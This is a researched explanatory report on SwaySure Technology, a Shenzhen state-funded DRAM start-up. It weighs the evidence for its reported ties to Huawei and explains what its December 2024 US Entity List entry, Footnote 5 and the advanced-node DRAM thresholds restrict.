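# SwaySure Technology: a Shenzhen memory-chip company, its reported ties to Huawei, and the US controls on it

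## What SwaySure is, who owns it and what it set out to make

SwaySure Technology is a memory-chip company in Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city where Huawei also has its headquarters. A fund owned by the city government set it up in March 2022. Press reports have said from the start that it plans to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. Its Chinese name is 昇维旭, which some English-language sources write as Shengweixu or shorten to SWX.

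SwaySure is so far a minor company. China's main commercial DRAM maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei. A South China Morning Post report of May 2026, which a user reposted on the chip forum SemiWiki, described CXMT as widely regarded as the only domestic DRAM maker to have reached mass production. If that is right, SwaySure had not yet made chips in volume four years after its founding.

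In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added SwaySure to the Entity List, in large part because of its reported ties to Huawei. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on the list. *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025), a series in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, lists SwaySure among three "obscure yet strategically vital" chipmakers in Shenzhen. DIGITIMES has also relayed South Korean reports that SwaySure belongs to a network of firms under Huawei's control.

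A second Chinese company that could make DRAM at scale, alongside CXMT, would also matter a good deal to Chinese buyers and to the US officials who try to slow them down. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held 94% of the world DRAM market in 2021, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights cited in Wang's *SwaySure Yukio Sakamoto to Break into DRAM Industry* (2022). Two are South Korean and one is American, so a Chinese buyer that lost access to them would have had few other places to go. Global Times' *China's memory chip companies post surging half-year earnings growth* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI servers account for more than half of DRAM demand, in a market close to its worst shortage in 15 years. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan (US$11.6 billion) in the first half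 of 2026, after a loss of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier.

### DRAM, fabs and high-bandwidth memory

A DRAM chip is a grid of billions of identical cells. Each cell stores one bit using a capacitor, which holds a tiny electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as its gate. A charged capacitor stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. To read a cell, the chip opens the gate and measures the slight change in voltage on the wire outside. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip must then write the bit back. The charge also leaks away, so the chip refreshes every cell many times a second. The "dynamic" in DRAM's full name refers to this refreshing. The American engineer Robert Dennard, commemorated in the Kyoto Prize's *In Memory of Dr. Dennard*, invented the basic structure.

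Progress in DRAM mostly means fitting more cells into each square millimetre. Engineers track this with the half-pitch, which is half the spacing of the repeated lines in the grid. A narrower capacitor must still hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so manufacturers build capacitors as very tall, thin columns. Forming billions of these without defects is among the hardest parts of making DRAM.

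A fab is a factory that makes chips on round silicon wafers. Machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away unwanted material, repeating the cycle over hundreds of steps. Large memory fabs use wafers 12 inches (300 mm) across, and the industry measures their capacity in wafers per month. The Japanese DRAM maker Elpida Memory, for example, could process more than 185,000 a month, by Wang's account. Many of the machines come from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, so export controls can badly hurt a new fab.

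High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM packaged in stacks. The manufacturer runs vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through each DRAM chip, grinds the chips thin and bonds eight or more of them on top of a base chip that manages the flow of data. The stack sits beside an AI processor. Thousands of short wires connect the layers, and a very wide connection runs from the stack to the processor, so data moves far faster than it could from ordinary memory modules further away. To produce HBM, a company must be able to make good DRAM and must also learn to make the vias and the stacks.

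### The city's money

SwaySure began with registered capital of 5 billion yuan (about US$747 million), all of it from the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. Deng and Pan reported this in *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, June 2022), citing Qichacha, a Chinese platform for company-registry data. Kim, in *China Ignites Ambition for 'Semiconductor Rise'*, gives the same figures from Qichacha, and Wang gives them from Chinese state media, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent sources would be. A registry entry is decent evidence of who owned a company on a given date. Registered capital is a weaker guide to the company's means, because it records what shareholders have undertaken to pay in, which may be more than they have paid. Even if fully paid, 5 billion yuan would be enough to hire people and start work, but not to buy a large modern memory fab.

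SwaySure's owner is Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a fund that Shenzhen's state-asset commission, the office that manages the city's companies, founded in May 2019 and wholly owns. The group's *2021 年度报告* (its annual report for 2021) describes its purpose in the language of Chinese industrial policy, as serving national strategy and tackling the "chokepoint" technologies that foreign governments can withhold. Deng and Pan connect SwaySure to the same programme, under which Shenzhen wanted a semiconductor cluster by 2025.

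Other parts of that cluster already existed. In 2021 the fund set up PXW (鹏芯微), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and SiCarrier (新凯来), which makes chipmaking tools. It also put 1.435 billion yuan into a Shenzhen plant of SMIC, China's largest foundry, for a 12-inch line with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. A memory maker would fit this group, but the 2021 report does not mention SwaySure, though its timeline runs into the first half of 2022. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2022 年度报告* (2023), which covers the year SwaySure was founded, does not mention it either. That report lists the fund's main chip investments but, without explanation, omits PXW and SiCarrier, both of which the previous report had presented. The omission could reflect discretion about sensitive projects or a change in who held them.

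It is unclear how the fund accounted for SwaySure. A parent that owns all of a chipmaker would normally include the chipmaker's cash, machines and unfinished factories in its own consolidated balance sheet. At the end of 2022, the fund's consolidated balance sheet showed 1.6 billion yuan in cash, 257 million yuan in fixed assets and no construction in progress. SwaySure may have received or spent little of its 5 billion yuan by then. The stake may also have changed since June, or the fund may not have counted SwaySure as a subsidiary under its control, though that is hard to reconcile with a 100% stake. The fund's shareholdings in other companies grew from 6.0 billion to 23.1 billion yuan over the year, and SwaySure may be included in that figure, but the accounts do not break it down by company.

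Howarth's *Remembering the late Japanese memory lodestar Yukio Sakamoto*, a 2024 DIGITIMES obituary, mentions in passing that Huawei had invested in SwaySure, which would mean that the city was not the company's only funder. Howarth gives no date, amount or source. An investment after June 2022 would be consistent with the registry record, but one sentence in an obituary is weak evidence that it happened. The city seems to have stayed involved, since *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push*, a 2026 article, says that SwaySure receives municipal support.

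State-funded chipmaking has a poor record in China. Kim cites a January 2022 Wall Street Journal count of at least six large Chinese chip-manufacturing projects that had failed in three years, at a cost of at least US$2.3 billion. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM maker, came to a halt after the United States accused it of involvement in the theft of Micron's technology. HSMC of Wuhan hired a celebrated former TSMC engineer as chief executive, then went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. The Shenzhen fund warned in its 2021 report that new projects would face stricter supervision because so many cities were racing to build chip plants.

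### Sakamoto and Liu

SwaySure became known outside China in June 2022, when it named Yukio Sakamoto, then 74, as its chief strategy officer. Sakamoto was the best-known figure in Japan's memory-chip industry, though an unusual one. He was more a manager who knew the DRAM business than a chip designer. According to Howarth, he attended a college of physical education, joined Texas Instruments in Japan in 1970 and rose to vice president there.

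Sakamoto's reputation rested on Elpida, which NEC and Hitachi had formed in 1999 by pooling their DRAM operations. *Elpida Memory*, a company history, records that by 2002 its market share had fallen to about 4% and its parents refused to put in more equity. Sakamoto took over as president that November. Elpida's revenue reached a record 514.3 billion yen in the year to March 2011, but the company went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it the following year. Sakamoto always held that the banks had pulled out a year too soon. *Filing for corporate reorganisation and the sale to Micron Technology (2012)* says the numbers partly support him, since the business made a net profit of 39 billion yen in its first quarter under Micron, from April to June 2013. But the same history adds that finding the money for that extra year was also management's job. DRAM prices swing sharply, so a producer needs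 an owner who can keep funding it through the bad years. A city government with an industrial plan might be such an owner, which may be part of what drew Sakamoto to Shenzhen.

Before SwaySure, Sakamoto had tried to build DRAM for a Chinese owner. On 15 November 2019 Tsinghua Unigroup, a Beijing chip group, appointed him senior vice president and head of its Japanese subsidiary, according to SemiMedia's *Ex-Elpida CEO joins Tsinghua Unigroup* (2019). The aim was mass production within five years. Sakamoto told Japanese media that Unigroup planned a development centre in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, with 70 to 100 engineers, according to SemiMedia's summary of the interview, *Yukio Sakamoto* (2019). A fab in Chongqing, in south-western China, was to make the chips. Wang writes that US sanctions and recruitment problems hindered the project, and in 2021 Unigroup collapsed under its debts.

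It is unknown whether Sakamoto brought any of those engineers with him. Commentators at the time saw his appointment as part of a wider Chinese effort to recruit foreign talent, and Deng and Pan note that Taiwan had threatened to prosecute anyone who helped transfer chip expertise to the mainland. But the only people they name at SwaySure are Sakamoto and the chief executive, Liu Xiaoqiang.

Liu came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in contract manufacturing of advanced chips. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, which Deng and Pan cite, reported that Liu had run several TSMC plants, resigned about three years earlier and kept a low profile since. Kim also describes a former TSMC plant manager named Liu Xiaochang, evidently the same person. So SwaySure started with one person who knew how to run a fab and another who knew how to run a DRAM company. It is unclear from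 their careers where SwaySure would get a DRAM manufacturing process, the detailed recipe for the cell and its capacitor, because TSMC mainly makes processors and other logic chips, and Elpida's technology had gone to Micron.

Sakamoto had said that this would be his last job, and it was. He died on 15 February 2024, Howarth reports, about twenty months after his appointment. The National Diet Library's *坂本, 幸雄, 1947-2024* (2006), a Japanese catalogue record with later updates, confirms the year. In July 2026 Sohail (2026), in *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage*, relayed a rumour about a large new DRAM plant in Shenzhen, with a former TSMC director as chief executive and a former Elpida executive as strategist. Those descriptions fit Liu and Sakamoto. If they are the people meant, the rumour presented four-year-old appointments as news, more than two years after Sakamoto's death.

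### What the company has said

SwaySure has said little publicly about itself. Its main statement is a June 2022 post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, announcing Sakamoto's appointment. In the post, as Kim quotes it, Sakamoto says the company has "new memory technology with strong competitiveness", along with ample funds and capable staff. The language is promotional and vague. "New memory technology" could mean a new approach to the DRAM cell, a different kind of memory, or nothing specific.

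The passages that Kim and Deng and Pan quote do not contain the word DRAM. Reporters inferred that SwaySure set out to make it, and the inference is sound, since a company with other plans would hardly have hired the former head of Elpida. The company appears never to have disclosed a product, a half-pitch, a customer or a date for first production, and the quoted parts of its statement do not mention HBM. It has not said whether it wants to sell to phone makers, server makers or anyone else. Three years after the announcement, DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fab (2)* still introduced it as "a relatively unknown company with international roots". When the plant rumour spread in 2026, tbreak, a technology site, traced it to a single account on X and noted that neither SwaySure, Huawei nor the Chinese authorities had confirmed any of it.

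## The evidence that SwaySure works for Huawei

Journalists and officials have described four different ties between SwaySure and Huawei, and they often switch between them within a paragraph. Huawei might own part of SwaySure, or control it without owning it, for instance by choosing the managers or deciding what the fab makes. It might lend engineers and technology or help to raise money, or it might only be a customer. Part-ownership would conflict with the registry data of June 2022, which showed the city's fund holding every share. Control, technical help or a supply contract would be consistent with that data and might leave no public trace.

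### The trade group's presentation

The claim reached a wide audience in August 2023, when Bloomberg reported on a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's trade group in Washington. Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), which carries Reuters' summary, gives the main allegations: Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants, was building three others and was receiving an estimated $30 billion in state funding. TechNode adds that some of this funding was coming from Shenzhen.

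Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, a fuller second-hand account, lists five plants. It says Huawei had bought facilities from Fujian Jinhua and from Qingdao Si'En, a maker of microcontrollers and power chips. Huawei was also helping to build two more, for PXW and for Shenzhen Pensun Technology (also called PST or Pengxinxu). The article lists SwaySure separately, as a state-backed company that would supply Huawei and whose fab was to make memory chips for cars, consumer electronics and wearable devices.

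The 2023 claim about SwaySure seems to have concerned a future customer relationship, which is much milder than the headline. Tom's Hardware does not count SwaySure as the third plant under construction, although one could argue that it must be, since two plants bought and three being built make five. The article also mentions at least three "additional" fabs without naming them.

SwaySure had described its market differently. *Huawei could become a DRAM fabber* (Mellor, 2026) reports that when SwaySure hired Sakamoto in 2022, it said it planned DRAM for data centres, mobile phones and other uses, with research teams in China and Japan. This account is more specific than the passages quoted in the 2022 press reports. Memory chips for phones, cars and wearables would suit Huawei, but they would also suit many other Chinese buyers.

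The SIA does not seem to have published the presentation. TechNode describes it as a talk to the association's members that Bloomberg saw, and Verdict also says Bloomberg learned of the claims at an in-person presentation. Everything the public knows about it therefore comes through Bloomberg. It is unclear whether the SIA named SwaySure or Bloomberg added the name. Tom's Hardware attributes the network as a whole to the SIA but credits Bloomberg with sorting the plants into those Huawei bought and those it was helping to build. The Reuters and TechNode summaries do not mention SwaySure.

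The SIA has its own interests in the matter. Mobile World Live lists Samsung, TSMC, Intel and ASML among its members. Samsung would lose sales to a successful Chinese DRAM maker, while ASML sells chipmaking machines and would lose customers in a crackdown on Chinese fabs. But because its members include toolmakers, the SIA is also well placed to hear who is really ordering the tools, so it would be a mistake to dismiss its warning as lobbying.

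The alleged method relies on the Entity List covering named organisations. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and would need a licence to buy an American etching machine. An unlisted company could buy one without that licence, although other US export rules might still apply. If the company then ran its fab on Huawei's behalf, Huawei would get the chips. SwaySure stayed off the list for its first two years and nine months, so the method could have worked in that time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that Huawei might be able to get round the restrictions if it was building plants under other companies' names. Neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware names a machine that reached Huawei this way.

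### Washington takes up the claim

In March 2024, Hawkins (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the Biden administration was considering blacklisting several Chinese chip firms with links to Huawei. The year before, Huawei had produced a smartphone processor that many in Washington thought was beyond its abilities. Anonymous sources familiar with the discussions named Si'En, SwaySure and PST as possible targets, and said that officials had not made final decisions.

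This was good evidence of what officials were considering, and the listing nine months later confirmed it. It is weaker evidence that SwaySure was tied to Huawei. Hawkins's sources said that most of the possible targets had appeared in the SIA presentation as plants that Huawei had acquired or was building, so officials may have started from the same list as the press. Because the sources said only "most", SwaySure may not have been on that list. The administration was also considering sanctions on CXMT, so a company did not have to be a Huawei front to become a candidate.

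The congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the most explicit argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 16 October 2024 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, asked her to act against SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En. They based their argument on PXW, which the Commerce Department had listed in December 2022 because it might pass goods on to an organisation already on the list. The Shenzhen fund controls both PXW and SwaySure and, they believed, Pengxinxu. They argued that sister companies in the same industry, with reported ties to Huawei, would carry the same risk.

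The shared owner is not enough to show that SwaySure works for Huawei, because the Shenzhen fund also invested in SMIC's plant in the city, and that doesn't prove Huawei runs SMIC. The argument therefore depends mostly on the reported ties. According to the letter, former Huawei executives run SwaySure, and the company engages in "supply chain collaboration and research" with Huawei.

The sourcing for both is thin. The footnote cites two posts on the Chinese search site Baidu. One is titled "Is Shengweixu related to Huawei?", and the other's title concerns a DRAM patent that "HW" and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied for together. For the wider network, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cite Bloomberg's August 2023 story. The claim about executives also fits poorly with the only two managers named in the 2022 press, Liu, who came from TSMC, and Sakamoto, who came from Elpida. Huawei people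 may have joined later or in less visible roles, but a Baidu answer is weak evidence that they did.

In their letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cite an October 2023 Bloomberg story about Taiwanese firms working on Huawei's chip plants. This reference could be stronger, because they mention that reporters had visited sites to check the companies' connections but do not say what the visits found or whether any reporters went to SwaySure.

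### The shared floors and the missing alias

The nearest thing to a documentary clue is a shared address in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). One of the three addresses it gives for SwaySure is floors 54 to 56 of Building C, Digital Innovation Center, 328 Mintang Road, in Shenzhen's Longhua district. The entry for Pengxinxu gives the same three floors.

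Two unrelated companies would be unlikely to have the same three floors of a tower, so the overlap supports the idea that SwaySure and Pengxinxu are sister companies. SwaySure's other addresses are in Longhua and Longgang districts, and Pengxinxu's are in Pingshan. This looks like a shared office with separate working sites, though the entries are undated, so the companies may not have been there at the same time. None of this points to Huawei in particular. A city fund that owns two young chip companies might well house them together to save money, and a hidden operator running both might do the same.

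The aliases listed for SiCarrier, the toolmaker, include "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" and "Huawei Starlight Department", so US officials evidently regarded SiCarrier as another name for a unit of Huawei. SwaySure's four aliases, by contrast, are all versions of its own name. The officials may have had no comparable information on SwaySure, or they may have chosen not to publish it. The stated reason for listing SwaySure was a "significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's chipmaking efforts, which is compatible with any of the four ties. The notice gives no source for the SiCarrier aliases, so an outsider cannot check those either.

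### Three plants in Guanlan

The best independent reporting on SwaySure so far is a May 2025 Financial Times report that described three chip plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, one run by Huawei and the other two by SiCarrier and SwaySure. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper drew on sources close to the manufacturers, visits to the area and Planet Labs satellite pictures. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) adds that the pictures show the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants going up quickly after construction began in 2022.

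Satellite pictures can date a building and show what stands next to it, but not who gives the orders inside, so the Financial Times relied on people for that. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports what the newspaper learned from them, which is that Huawei was helping the two companies behind the scenes to attract investment and was sharing staff and technology with them. This is the most specific claim anyone has made of practical help to SwaySure, and it does not rest on the SIA presentation. heise gives a less dramatic reading, in which toolmakers and chipmakers normally work together on production lines, though not to this extent, and close links between separate Chinese companies are common where cities give large subsidies.

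Summaries of the same article differ on whether Huawei controls SwaySure's and SiCarrier's plants. DIGITIMES says the two companies operate them with Huawei's support "but no formal ties". Asia Business Daily reports a widely held assessment that Huawei effectively controls the plants, but does not identify who holds it.

Asia Business Daily also writes that SwaySure supplies Huawei with memory chips for cars and electronic devices. This is doubtful, because the same article says the plants were still in testing and at least a year from full operation, and a year later SwaySure had apparently still not reached mass production. SwaySure may have delivered samples or small batches. But the products closely match the ones Tom's Hardware listed in 2023, and the 2025 article may just restate the old plan in the present tense.

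### Eleven fabs under seven firms

That month, Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, relayed still broader reports by two South Korean outlets, The Elec and Quasarzone, that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven companies with at least 11 fabs. (An IDM, or integrated device manufacturer, both designs and makes its chips.) The seven were SwaySure, PXW, PST, Si'En, Fujian Jinhua, Pengjin High-Tech and a Dongguan company called DGGMT.

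The evidence for this claim of control is industry talk. One insider told the Korean press that people in the business regard all these companies as "being under Huawei", and that factory employees say so too. Such widespread talk deserves some weight, because engineers change jobs and know who interviews them. But it is still hearsay, and much of it may have started with press coverage that was nearly two years old by then.

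The details give reason for doubt. Tsai and Li count nine production fabs, five at Si'En and two each at PXW and PST. The Elec's reading of satellite images adds three at SwaySure, for a total of twelve, not counting Fujian Jinhua's lines. At least five fabs, some of them at Si'En, PST and SwaySure, were reportedly capable of processes below 7 nanometres, close to the most advanced in the world. Two years earlier, Tom's Hardware had put PST at 28 to 40 nanometres and Si'En at 28 to 180, so this would be an extraordinary jump. Sources also told the Korean outlets that a plant the Financial Times had identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. Since people who follow the industry closely disagree about whose plant it is, satellite images alone will not settle who controls it.

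One of SwaySure's fabs reportedly uses only Chinese-made tools from SiCarrier. If so, SwaySure depends on a company that US officials treat as part of Huawei, and Huawei engineers could have a lot of influence over how the fab works. But the city's fund also set up SiCarrier, so the fund could have arranged the purchase without Huawei.

Tsai and Li's article contains evidence both for and against Huawei owning part of SwaySure. They cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei and the Shenzhen fund had both invested in the company, but they also write that the fund wholly owns the group's Shenzhen companies. Both could be true if Huawei's investment took some form other than shares, or if Huawei has since sold its stake. Howarth's passing remark in 2024 that Huawei had invested may come from the same Bloomberg report, in which case it isn't additional evidence. No share register or filing showing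 a Huawei stake has come to light.

### What Huawei, SwaySure and Beijing have said

Neither Huawei nor the SIA responded to Reuters in August 2023. By May 2025 Huawei had denied any connection with SwaySure or SiCarrier, according to Asia Business Daily's account of the Financial Times article. It has also rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed fabs, as *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* notes.

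Huawei's flat denial of any connection to SwaySure would rule out even a supply contract, which is more than Huawei needed to deny. Huawei also had an obvious motive to deny a connection, since admitting control of SwaySure would have confirmed the case for sanctions. It has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier too, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. If the Commerce Department is right that SiCarrier is an alias for a Huawei department, that denial was false. Huawei's denial about SwaySure would then deserve less trust, but this is not evidence that SwaySure has the same relationship to Huawei.

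SwaySure seems to have made no public comment, and Tsai and Li write that none of the seven companies publicly links itself to Huawei. The Chinese government has objected to the sanctions without addressing the facts. After Hawkins's story, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson urged the United States "not to take wrong actions" and accused it of abusing export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Warns US Against Possible New Export Controls on Chip Firms*. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to comment.

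### Which reports are independent

The volume of coverage makes the case look stronger than it is. The 2023 stories and much of the congressional letter rely on Bloomberg's account of the SIA presentation. The Financial Times did its own reporting in Guanlan, which is the main reason to take the claim of practical help seriously. But its reporting was not wholly independent of the US government, since TrendForce notes that it cited Commerce Department information for its map of Huawei's chip companies. The Korean outlets had their own unnamed insiders, who may have been repeating what they had read. The US government may also have had intelligence that nobody outside it has seen.

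Later articles mostly repeat this material. In July 2026 Mellor wrote that evidence was "mounting" that Huawei was building its own DRAM plants. Part of that evidence was the list of 11 fabs, which Mellor took from Jukan, an analyst who posts on X. Tsai and Li had already cited a post by Jukan about the same list in 2025. Mellor also reported Jukan's view that Huawei was working through a "joint venture" with SwaySure. The term implies shared ownership, but there is still no documentary evidence of that.

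Five days later, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeated the claims about the joint venture and the 11 fabs from Mellor's article. It dated the first reported link between the companies to 2025, two years too late. It also treated the Entity List as the strongest corroboration, on the grounds that US investigators must have concluded that the companies "function as one network". The 2024 notice contains no such conclusion about SwaySure.

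## What the US listing forbids and what it leaves open

SwaySure has been on the Entity List since 2 December 2024. Its entry contains a licence requirement, a footnote number and several equipment codes. Readers need a second rule to understand the codes, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect the same day. BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods may go abroad and to whom.

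### The finding against SwaySure

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a single reason for listing SwaySure and nine other Chinese companies: they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei". Those efforts support the Chinese government's goal of producing "advanced-node" chips at home to modernise its military. "Advanced-node" is a legal term with numerical limits.

This is a judgement about what SwaySure might do, not a finding that it makes advanced chips or that Huawei owns it. Officials were more direct about more than a hundred other organisations in the same rule, mostly suppliers of chipmaking tools, materials and software, which they said "aid in the development or production of ICs for military end use".

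The legal standard for a listing is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or that it poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to prove ownership or control, and a likely supply relationship might well be enough. BIS did not publish any such facts about SwaySure.

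Adding a name to the list is also easier than removing one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry.

### Which goods need a licence

SwaySure's suppliers need a licence for "all items subject to the EAR". These include anything shipped from the United States and anything of American origin elsewhere, so the rule covers replacement valves as well as etching machines. The supplier has to apply for the licence and can't use most of the standing permissions otherwise available to exporters.

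The restrictions also cover software. The companion rule puts licence keys under the same controls as the programs they unlock, even if the customer had the program before being listed. If SwaySure had been renting American chip-design software by the year, the vendor would need US permission to renew the key.

For the machines that matter most to a modern fab, BIS presumes that it will refuse. It considers other applications case by case. The dividing line is a list of Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), the codes that sort goods on the US control list. In plain words, the codes under presumption of denial cover:

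- **Parts of 3B001:** machines that grow thin silicon layers at low temperature, advanced etching and deposition machines, the more accurate deep-ultraviolet scanners (which print circuit patterns with light), some advanced wafer cleaners, and accessories for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind.
- **3B002.c:** machines that inspect EUV masks, the templates for the patterns.
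- **3B993:** a tier of somewhat less advanced equipment, including scanners with looser alignment, deep-hole etchers, annealing machines and tools that look for defects on patterned wafers.
- **3B994:** certain ion implanters, which fire atoms into silicon to change its electrical behaviour, and some optical measuring tools.

Code 3B993 includes etchers that can cut holes less than 40 nanometres wide and over 30 times as deep as they are wide, which BIS says DRAM makers need to form the capacitor. It also covers machines that coat such holes with a strong insulator. The covered parts of 3B001 include etchers for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in HBM stacks, and machines that thin the back of a wafer until the vias show. SwaySure would therefore face a presumption of denial both for advanced DRAM tools and for the tools to stack the chips.

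BIS says that 3B993 and 3B994 equipment has legitimate uses in older kinds of chipmaking, so it does not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of denial, but SwaySure's entry applies that presumption to it. Basic production and test equipment, chemicals, spare parts and other goods outside the named codes also need a licence, but BIS reviews those applications case by case.

The list covers EUV accessories but not EUV scanners, which fall under a neighbouring code. This omission is unlikely to help SwaySure, because a separate rule requires a licence to send the scanners anywhere in China.

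### Harsher and milder entries

Pengxinxu, the sister company that shares SwaySure's office address, got the same terms. Si'En Qingdao, the third chipmaker in the group, got a presumption of denial for everything. BIS does not explain the difference. It may reflect stronger evidence against Si'En or different plans at its plant, but both explanations are guesses.

Wuhan Xinxin, another chipmaker listed that day, qualified for a licence exception that SwaySure does not have. Suppliers can send Wuhan Xinxin some older equipment without applying for a licence, but they must notify BIS 45 days ahead and later confirm that nobody is using the equipment for advanced chips.

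More surprisingly, CXMT was not among the 140 additions or the 14 revised entries in December 2024, although Hawkins reported that it was also a candidate. Officials left out an established producer but listed SwaySure, a start-up with no known volume production, on some of the strictest terms available. That makes sense if they cared mainly about the Huawei connection, since CXMT would have been the obvious target if the aim had been to limit China's DRAM output.

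### How Footnote 5 covers foreign machines

An ordinary Entity List entry can leave much foreign equipment unrestricted. A machine made outside the United States is normally not subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for goods going to China. SwaySure's entry is marked with a superscript 5, which greatly narrows this exclusion. Sixteen organisations received the mark in December 2024, including PXW and the DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua.

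Footnote 5 lowers the permitted American share to zero for most types of chipmaking equipment if the machine contains an American chip on the US control list. It also extends the controls to machines with no American parts, through a foreign direct product rule. That rule applies if the maker used certain US technology or software, or if a factory with US-derived tools produced the machine or a component inside it.

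The component may be a single chip. BIS found US-derived tools so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one. It tells exporters to treat any chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies, and to resolve the question before shipping. Almost all modern chipmaking machines could fall under the rule, because they are full of electronics.

But BIS then exempted much of the trade. Footnote 5 generally does not require a US licence for shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. BIS reasoned that these governments belong to international export-control arrangements and can impose their own restrictions on the machines. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not among the 33.

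### One etching machine on its way to Shenzhen

Suppose SwaySure orders an etcher for deep DRAM capacitor holes from a company that is headquartered in Singapore and builds the machine there. The etcher has no American parts, but it contains chips, so the seller should assume that the rule covers it. Because the seller also knows who the customer is, it must apply to BIS for a license before shipping. It should expect a refusal because the etcher falls under 3B993.

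The rule applies even to sales through a middleman if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that SwaySure is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. It also covers parts that will go into equipment SwaySure has ordered from someone else.

Whether the listing restricts a sale depends on the seller's home country, the place of shipment and the type of machine. The table compares the deep-hole etcher with a basic etcher classified under 3B991 and shows only what is required under Footnote 5.

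| Seller and route | Deep-hole etcher (3B993) | Basic etcher (3B991) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| Japanese company, from Singapore | Licence, presumption of denial | No US licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence with presumption of denial, unless Seoul has an equivalent control | No US licence |
| Singaporean company, from Singapore | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case by case |
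| Chinese company, within China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case by case |

Buying machines from Japan is the largest opening, though it is more limited than it appears. A seller shipping from Japan still needs a US licence if the machine contains more American content than the ordinary 25% allowance. American-made spare parts also need a licence, and the Japanese government may refuse the export under its own law.

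The last row is the strangest because the rule, read literally, would require SiCarrier, which is itself on the Entity List, to get the US government's permission before selling SwaySure an etcher containing a chip made with US-derived tools. SiCarrier seems unlikely to apply, and US officials probably couldn't stop the sale. The rule can have much more effect on a foreign supplier that needs American customers or components.

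BIS also anticipated that a listed company might reappear under another name. It warned exporters to look more closely at a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or that asks for equipment designed for a former customer now on the list. These are only warning signs, so an exporter that investigates and finds an innocent explanation may go ahead.

### When DRAM counts as advanced

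Until December 2024, BIS counted DRAM as advanced-node if its half-pitch, or half the line spacing, was 18 nanometres or less. But manufacturers could pack in more memory without shrinking the lines, by using a more compact cell or stacking chips. BIS's new definition dropped half-pitch and counted DRAM as advanced-node if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density exceeded 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

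The standard DRAM cell measures two half-pitches by three, so its area is 6F², where F is the half-pitch. At 28 nanometres, the cell's area is 6 × 28² = 4,704 square nanometres, or about 0.0047 square micrometres, which is well over twice the limit in the cell-area test. At 18 nanometres, it is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

For standard cells, the new limit is roughly equivalent to the old one, in line with BIS's stated aim of leaving the current effect of the controls unchanged. A standard cell at exactly 18 nanometres, which the old definition included, has an area of 0.00194 square micrometres and falls just outside the new limit. A more compact 4F² cell now falls within the limit at any half-pitch below about 21.8 nanometres.

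The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits in January 2025, the same month it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), DRAM now counts as advanced if its cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if its density exceeds 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if a die (one individual chip) has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

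For a standard cell, 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of about 20.8 nanometres, so the revision covers roughly one more generation of older DRAM. A 28-nanometre cell is still far too large to be covered.

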